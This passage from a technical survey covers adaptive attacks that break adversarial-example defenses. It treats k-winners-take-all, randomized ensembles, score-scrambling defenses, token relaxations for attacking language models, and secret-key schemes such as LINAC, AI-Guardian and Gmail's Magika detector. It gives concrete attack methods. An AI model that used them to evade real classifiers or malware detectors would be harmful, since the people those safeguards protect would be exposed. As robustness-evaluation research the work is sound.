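φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

With k = 2, outputs of (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) become (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 0.51, the result becomes (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0), and two values change by about 0.5. A deep network repeats this selection at every layer. The designers intended these jumps to invalidate the gradient.

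Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead as the input changed by up to 0.1% of the pixel range in a random direction, and found flat stretches separated by jumps. The gradient describes the slope of the current stretch but not the jump at its end. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They therefore estimated the slope over a wider neighborhood. A standard estimate of this kind compares the loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of x:

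g(x) = (1/(Mσ²)) · Σ [L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ)] · δⱼ

Each δⱼ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the sum covers M/2 pairs. A direction in which the loss tends to rise gets a positive weight, even if the loss rises only in jumps. The result approximates the gradient of the average loss around x. This average is smooth even when the loss is not.

Tramèr's group describes its method as finite differences, but its printed formula averages gradients at the shifted points instead of differences between losses. This is probably a slip, because averaged gradients would miss the jumps. The derivation of EOT swaps the order of the average and the derivative, which is not valid when the loss jumps at points that depend on the picture. For a rounding defense, where the identity surrogate works well, all the gradients at the shifted points would be zero.

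The attack used a noise level of 8/255, the same as its perturbation budget, and 20,000 perturbations per step for 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per picture. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. The activation function had therefore removed nearly all the benefit of that training. Tramèr and his co-authors leave open whether BPDA with a smooth version of k-winners-take-all would also work.

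### Randomized ensembles

A randomized ensemble holds several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. An attacker can compute the average gradient exactly when there are only two or three classifiers, as with DRIFT's four filters. But Dbouk and Shanbhag argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this gradient can be misleading.

Suppose the attacker can move a point up to an ℓ2 distance of 1 from (0, 0), and the defense uses each of two classifiers half the time. The first classifier fails when the first coordinate exceeds 0.9, and the second fails when the second coordinate does. In each, the correct class leads by 0.9 minus that classifier's coordinate.

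| Attacker's move | Classifiers fooled | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | One of two | 0.54 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | Neither | 0.60 |

The average loss is higher at the point that fools neither classifier. An attacker with a perfect optimizer would choose that point and measure a robust accuracy of 100%, although a different perturbation halves the accuracy. An attacker who follows the averaged gradient is in effect attacking a classifier halfway between the two, which the defense never uses. Computing the average more precisely cannot help, because average loss is the wrong quantity to maximize.

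Their attack, called ARC, works through the members one at a time:

1. Start with the classifier that the defense uses most often.
2. Approximate it by a linear function near the current picture, and find the closest decision boundary.
3. Combine the current perturbation with a step toward that boundary.
4. Keep the result only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise.
5. Continue with the next classifier, and repeat the whole cycle.

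ARC uses gradients to propose changes to the perturbation and accuracy to choose which ones to keep. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists within the budget, provided the ensemble's members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the input correctly. The proof does not extend to neural networks, whose linear approximation holds only locally.

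They tested a defense whose second network trains on adversarial examples made for the first. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the defense kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD on the average loss but only 40.7% against ARC. The first network alone kept 45.7% against ordinary PGD, so adding the second made the defense less robust. Adding ten random restarts to the attack on the average loss raised that loss, but accuracy was 63.0%, slightly above the 61.1% under the plain attack, as expected from the example above.

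The gap was larger for three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted about 87% of the examples made for the others but none of those made for itself. The ensemble kept 43.4% accuracy against PGD on the average loss and 14.9% against ARC. EOT does better against random resizing because a single perturbation can fool nearly all the possible draws, so raising the average loss also fools more draws.

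### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who cannot trust the gradient, or has no access to the network's weights, can work from its outputs. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates a gradient from queries, much like the attack on k-winners-take-all. In its simplest form, it draws random directions u and averages

[J(x + μu) − J(x)] / μ · u

where J is the attacker's objective and μ is a small distance. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is similar, but usually sets every entry of u to +1 or −1 by a coin toss and compares x + μu with x − μu. In both methods, μ has to be large enough to reach past flat stretches and small enough for the estimate to describe the area around x.

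Random search does not estimate a gradient. The Square attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the objective improves, and repeats. Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. They usually start from a heavily altered image that the classifier mislabels, then move it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. They typically need thousands of queries, whereas attacks that use scores may need a few dozen.

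Randomness harms each of these methods differently. NES divides the difference between two outputs by μ, so with μ = 0.01 it multiplies any random error in that difference by 100. Averaging over many directions cancels part of the error. Random search can accept a bad change because noise made its score look good, then reject real improvements because they look worse than that score. A decision-based attack isn't affected by noise in the scores unless the noise flips labels near the boundary, which can move the attack in the wrong direction.

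*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) bases a defense on this weakness of score-based attacks. For each query, the defense draws a random positive number and multiplies all the pre-softmax scores by it. The reported confidence changes, but the label stays the same, as it did when Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the scores.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 4 points. With m = 0.5, its probability exceeds the other's by 0.76. A changed picture that cuts the lead to 2 points is much better for the attacker, but with m = 5 the difference in probability rises to 0.9999, so random search would reject the change.

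Results on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 are consistent with this explanation. With m between 0.5 and 10 and a budget of 0.05, NES's success rate fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, and Square's fell from 100% to 59.9%. NES used 30 samples per step, which probably protected it somewhat.

Dashtbani and colleagues then adapted Square by repeating each query and averaging the outputs, which applies EOT without needing a derivative. The last column shows a different defense, which adds random noise to the input.

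| Repeats of each query | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise, level 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 74.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 94.9% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 84.9% |

The first three rows come from 2,000 pictures and at most 1,000 attack steps, and the others come from 1,000 pictures, so the sharp rise between 10 and 25 repeats may partly reflect a change in the test. The rows also differ in the number of queries, since 1,000 steps take 1,000 queries with one repeat and 10,000 with ten. With 10,000 queries and no repeats, Square reached 59.9%, more than it did with ten repeats.

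Each repeat uses a query that the attacker could have used to test a new candidate. At 100 repeats, a limit of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps, not the 500 that the paper states. This may be why success against input noise fell after 25 repeats. A higher query limit would probably raise the figures in the last row, and Dashtbani's group accepts that enough repeats could remove the effect of the randomness.

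The attacker may not need to average, because the paper's threat model lets them see the scaled scores. Dividing the correct class's lead over one rival by its lead over another cancels the scaling factor m exactly, so a search based on such ratios could learn from a single query. None of the reported attacks does this. As its designers say, the defense also doesn't affect decision-based attacks. A white-box attacker can leave out the scaling.

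A defense can also mislead a search without using randomness. AAA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, adjusts the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a wave, trapping the search in a false minimum. Dashtbani's group modified the Square attack to reverse direction after ten steps without progress, which raised its success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

Gradient-free attacks are therefore useful when a gradient is misleading, but they also have to be adapted to the defense. The designers of k-winners-take-all tested it against adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr's group notes that such transfers usually succeed less than half the time, whereas attacks that query the model directly and use only its labels can match gradient attacks if they run long enough.

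### Text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a small step along that gradient usually leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token. Rounding that point to the nearest token's embedding often restores the original token.

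Tokens have no natural order, unlike the levels of a rounded pixel, where the identity surrogate works. The nearest token in the direction the gradient suggests may be far away, and the loss there may be unrelated to the gradient at the starting token. Limits on the attacker's changes are also harder to define, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A relaxation replaces the choice of one token with a mixture that can change gradually. In the Gumbel-softmax method, the attacker adjusts a probability πᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. The method adds random noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ. Picking the largest sum would select each token with exactly its own probability, but that choice has no useful derivative, so the method computes weights instead:

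wᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The model then receives the weighted average of the embeddings. The temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a single token. Suppose three tokens have sums of 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows how fast the first token's weight grows as its own sum increases.

| Temperature τ | Weights | Derivative of the first weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.22 |
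| 0.25 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 0.0005 |

A high temperature gives a usable gradient but feeds the model a blend of tokens that no text could produce, and lowering the temperature until the input is almost a real token makes the gradient nearly vanish. Surrogates for pixel discretization and spiking networks involve the same trade-off.

An attacker can average over draws of the noise, as in EOT. In the straight-through version, the model receives the single most likely token on the forward pass, and the backward pass uses the derivative of the mixture of tokens, as in BPDA. This keeps the model's input realistic, but the gradient still comes from the mixture and may poorly predict the effect of swapping whole words. The attack succeeds only if the perturbation works as actual text.

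Recent evaluations of language-model defenses rely largely on automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers instead of gradients alone.

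## Secret keys: transformations the attacker cannot run

BPDA runs the real defense on every forward pass, and EOT samples from the defense's distribution, so both require the attacker to have a working copy of the defense. Some defenders try to keep attackers from having one by making the transformation depend on a secret key, as a cipher does.

### What a defender can withhold

If the defender hides only the random draw, EOT works as intended, as it did against random resizing. If the defender also hides the distribution, EOT still applies, but the attacker has to guess the distribution, as the makers of the printed turtle did for cameras and lighting.

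A defense with a fixed secret key computes the same function every time, and its designers train the classifier for that function alone. An attacker can average over guessed keys, but the classifier performs badly on pictures transformed with the wrong key, so its gradients on those pictures are unreliable. Withholding the weights has a similar effect, since the attacker can train other networks but cannot run the real one.

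Suppose a picture has two pixels and the key determines whether the defense swaps them. The loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first value the classifier receives and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. If the real key swaps the pixels, the attacker should lower the first pixel and raise the second, which raises the loss by 4 per unit of change. Averaging over both keys gives a gradient of +1 for each pixel, so the attacker raises both, and the loss rises by only 2 per unit. With more pixels, averaging cancels more of the gradient.

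### Shuffled pixels

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, shuffled all 784 pixels of each picture in a secret order and trained a classifier on the results. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the label of any submitted picture, but does not know the key or see the shuffled picture. On MNIST, C&W examples fooled an undefended classifier almost every time, but the defended classifier's error rate on them was only 9% to 15%. The one-step attack did better, at 18%, and a one-step attack beating an iterative one like C&W is a familiar warning sign. The adversarial examples seem to come from undefended networks, so the experiment mainly measures how well they transfer.

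Taran and colleagues argued that an attacker who can't observe the shuffled picture can neither apply BPDA nor train a "bypass" network to imitate the shuffling.

Shuffling a whole picture also destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) found that this shuffling reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures to 65% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet. They instead divided each picture into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and applied the same secret transformation to every block. One version shuffles the block's 48 color values, another inverts half of them, and a third encrypts half of them. On CIFAR-10, all three kept accuracy on unattacked pictures above 91%.

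Their attacker knows the weights and the algorithm but has neither the key nor any output computed with it. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Shuffling | Inversion | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with one guessed key | 3.3% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Average over 30 guessed keys | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Transfer from a substitute trained with another key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
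| PGD after a step-by-step key search | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |

The key search starts from a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier's accuracy on a batch of pictures improves. There are about 32 trillion ways to choose which half of the 48 values to invert, but the search made only about 11,000 trials. The search worked because a partly correct key gives a partly working classifier. A good cipher prevents this kind of search because a key with one wrong bit is as useless as a random one.

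AprilPyone and Kiya correctly argue that the identity surrogate fails here because the transformed image does not resemble the original. However, an attacker who learned the secret order could differentiate the shuffling exactly, so the protection depends entirely on the key.

Even their black-box attacks used guessed keys. But if a company applies the key on its own server, every answer it returns comes from the correctly keyed system, and an attacker can use those answers for a query-based attack. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) acknowledges that earlier keyed defenses do not withstand such attacks.

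### Training a bypass

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) proposed a more complicated keyed transformation called LINAC. For each picture, the defense trains a small network from scratch to output a pixel's color given its coordinates. It stops after 320 training steps and gives the classifier the activations of a middle layer, which are 256 numbers for each pixel. A 64-bit key determines the small network's starting weights and the order of the pixels during training.

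The attacker knows everything, including the classifier's weights, except the key. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, each on 100 pictures. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 30% with these keys and reached 57% with the best of them, compared with 93% with the correct key.

They then designed an attack that never runs the keyed transformation, the Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA):

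1. Freeze the defended classifier f.
2. Put a small trainable function h in front of it, in place of the secret transformation.
3. Train h on ordinary labeled pictures to minimize the average of L(f(h(x)), y).
4. Run PGD or another attack on f(h(x)), and submit the result to the real system.

Step 3 doesn't require any examples of the transformation's output. The classifier works well only on correctly transformed pictures, so h can lower the loss by learning to produce similar inputs. In the two-pixel example, h would learn to swap the pixels because the frozen classifier works only when they are swapped. Taran's group had overlooked this way of training a bypass, but it requires the classifier's weights, which their attacker may not have.

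Rusu's group tested PBA on LINAC and on their own version of block-wise shuffling. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under each of four different attacks.

| Network used to make the examples | Shuffling | LINAC |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Undefended classifier | 60.7% | 81.9% |
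| Classifier adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes | 30.6% | 55.0% |
| Classifier adversarially trained for ℓ2 changes | 21.2% | 39.2% |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with guessed keys | not tested | 75.6% |
| Ten simplified LINAC classifiers, with BPDA | not tested | 51.2% |
| Frozen classifier with the trained bypass | 0.0% | 35.3% |

The bypass broke the shuffling completely. Shuffling is linear and h was a linear layer, so h could in principle reproduce the shuffling exactly. Rusu's group did not test the encrypted version.

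For LINAC, the bypass was a single convolutional layer, which can only roughly approximate a transformation that involves training a network. With this bypass, the frozen classifier labeled 95.4% of unattacked pictures correctly, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The classifier therefore has no robustness of its own, and the remaining 35.3% accuracy comes from the mismatch between the bypass and the real transformation. A better bypass might reduce it further. Adversarially trained networks keep over 60% accuracy at this budget without any secret. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust.

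The simplified classifiers output the small network's reconstruction of the picture instead of its middle layer. The reconstruction resembles the original, so BPDA can be used. The attack transferred fairly well even though all ten keys were wrong. Combining the examples from all 23 networks other than the bypass lowered accuracy to 37.0%, nearly as far as the bypass did, but took about a hundred times as much computation as a standard evaluation.

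*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) accepts that adaptive attacks can defeat the earlier keyed defense and proposes a new one. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* still claims that adversarial attacks cannot break keyed defenses unless the key leaks. This claim contradicts the paper's concession about query-based attacks and the 0% result for shuffling.

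### Extracting the secret

An attacker who can query the system may be able to recover the secret. AI-Guardian, a defense published at a leading security conference in 2023, replaces certain pixels with a fixed secret pattern and then classifies the picture. The classifier is trained to give these pictures scrambled labels, which the defense unscrambles with a secret table. The classifier is public and also works on ordinary pictures.

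Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three secrets on MNIST:

1. To find the replaced pixels, submit a black picture and then 784 copies that each have one pixel changed. If the output stays exactly the same, the defense must have overwritten that pixel.
2. To find the label table, measure how easily a short attack on the public classifier turns each digit into each other digit. The easiest target is the scrambled label, because the classifier learned to output it after a small change to the picture.
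3. To find the pattern, use gradient descent to search for one that reproduces the defended system's answers from step 1.

Each step worked perfectly on 100 test models. Once the secrets are known, the defense is an ordinary differentiable function, and PGD reduced the official model's accuracy to 0% at the original paper's budget of 0.25. Targeted attacks succeeded 92% of the time. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction.

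AI-Guardian's answers depended so directly on its secrets that an attacker could recover the secret pattern with 785 queries. Its designers had argued that this would require hacking the server. They had also claimed that attacks replacing the central 90% of a picture succeeded less than 15% of the time, which was a warning sign.

### A retrained model with hidden weights

Gmail uses Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes, to choose which malware scanner to run on an attachment. Google had publicly released the same Magika weights it used in Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used gradients to choose which bytes to change. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files while keeping the files usable.

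They then tested what would happen if Google kept its weights secret. The attacker trains a substitute with the same architecture and similar data but a different random seed, and uses it to make adversarial files. With ten changed bytes, these files fooled the hidden model 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. With more substitutes, the attack minimizes the average loss over all of them, and its success rate approached that of a direct attack. This amounts to EOT with retrained networks in place of random transformations.

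Hiding the preprocessing as well made the attack require more computation but did not prevent it. When Nasr's group varied which bytes the hidden model reads, files made using a single substitute model transferred much less often. Success rose above 90% when the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen byte positions. An attacker who can query the system needs less computation, because test files can reveal the likely positions, but the attack still takes more work than attacking a model with known preprocessing.

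A secret key worked much better. Nasr and colleagues developed a defense that scrambles the bytes in groups of 16 with a single round of AES, a standard cipher, and trains the classifier on the scrambled bytes. An attacker who trained 512 substitute classifiers with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defense in Gmail.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a weak measure of security, because malware still works after an attacker changes hundreds of unimportant bytes. They also report that direct attacks on the keyed model work better than transfer attacks, and that enough random changes can succeed. They claim only that the public version of Magika no longer helps an attacker. They suspect that the defense works because file types differ so much, and that accuracy might drop more on harder tasks.

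### Keys in cryptography and in classifiers

Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep a key secret. But changing the key in these defenses requires retraining the classifier, whereas a cipher's key can be changed instantly. Taran and colleagues wanted every self-driving car to have its own key. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds keys into the network to stop adversarial examples from transferring, considers individual keys impractical for cheap mass-market devices and suggests a few dozen families of devices instead. A stolen key or a successful attack would then affect a whole family.

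Secrecy also conflicts with accuracy. A cipher should turn similar messages into unrelated outputs, but a classifier has to give similar pictures the same label, so the transformation must preserve much of what makes them similar. Shuffling whole ImageNet pictures destroyed accuracy, and Magika's accuracy fell sharply with more than one round of AES, although the full cipher uses at least ten. An accurate keyed classifier also learns from the same kind of data as an unkeyed one and has to agree with it on nearly every picture. The two are therefore likely to share some mistakes, which an attacker can exploit without the key, as the attack on LINAC did with examples transferred from adversarially trained networks.

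Athalye, Carlini and Wagner rejected the amount of computation an attack needs as a measure of robustness, but they had in mind attacks that take seconds or hours. Cryptography relies on problems that no feasible amount of computation can solve. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this kind of hardness can protect a classifier even when adversarial examples exist.

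Their proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message. Garg's group starts with any classification task whose classifier is vulnerable to changes in a few entries of the input, and builds a new task from it:

1. Generate a new pair of keys for each input x.
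2. Attach a signature of x and the public key to the input.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that an attacker cannot replace it with another key without exceeding the budget.
4. Have the new classifier check the signature first. It rejects the input if the check fails and otherwise uses the old classifier.

An attacker who changes x needs a new signature. Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and an attacker can fool it on 90%. In the new task, an attacker with unlimited computing power can still raise the error rate to about 90% by forging signatures, but with a realistic attacker it stays at about 5%. The theorem holds even if the attacker can query the classifier freely, which LINAC's threat model rules out.

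A second theorem covers classifiers that must always give an answer. For a specially constructed task with two labels, a realistic attacker almost never succeeds, while an unlimited one can make the classifier wrong about half the time. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that any such gap between realistic and unlimited attackers requires computational problems that are hard on average.

These theorems show that such tasks exist, but Garg's group leaves open whether the approach can work for image classification. The protection comes from signatures in the input, which ordinary photographs lack. A camera could sign its pictures, but it would also sign a picture of the adversarial turtle. By contrast, nobody has proved that breaking LINAC or the shuffling defenses requires finding the key or solving any other hard problem, and PBA showed that breaking block-wise shuffling requires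 neither.
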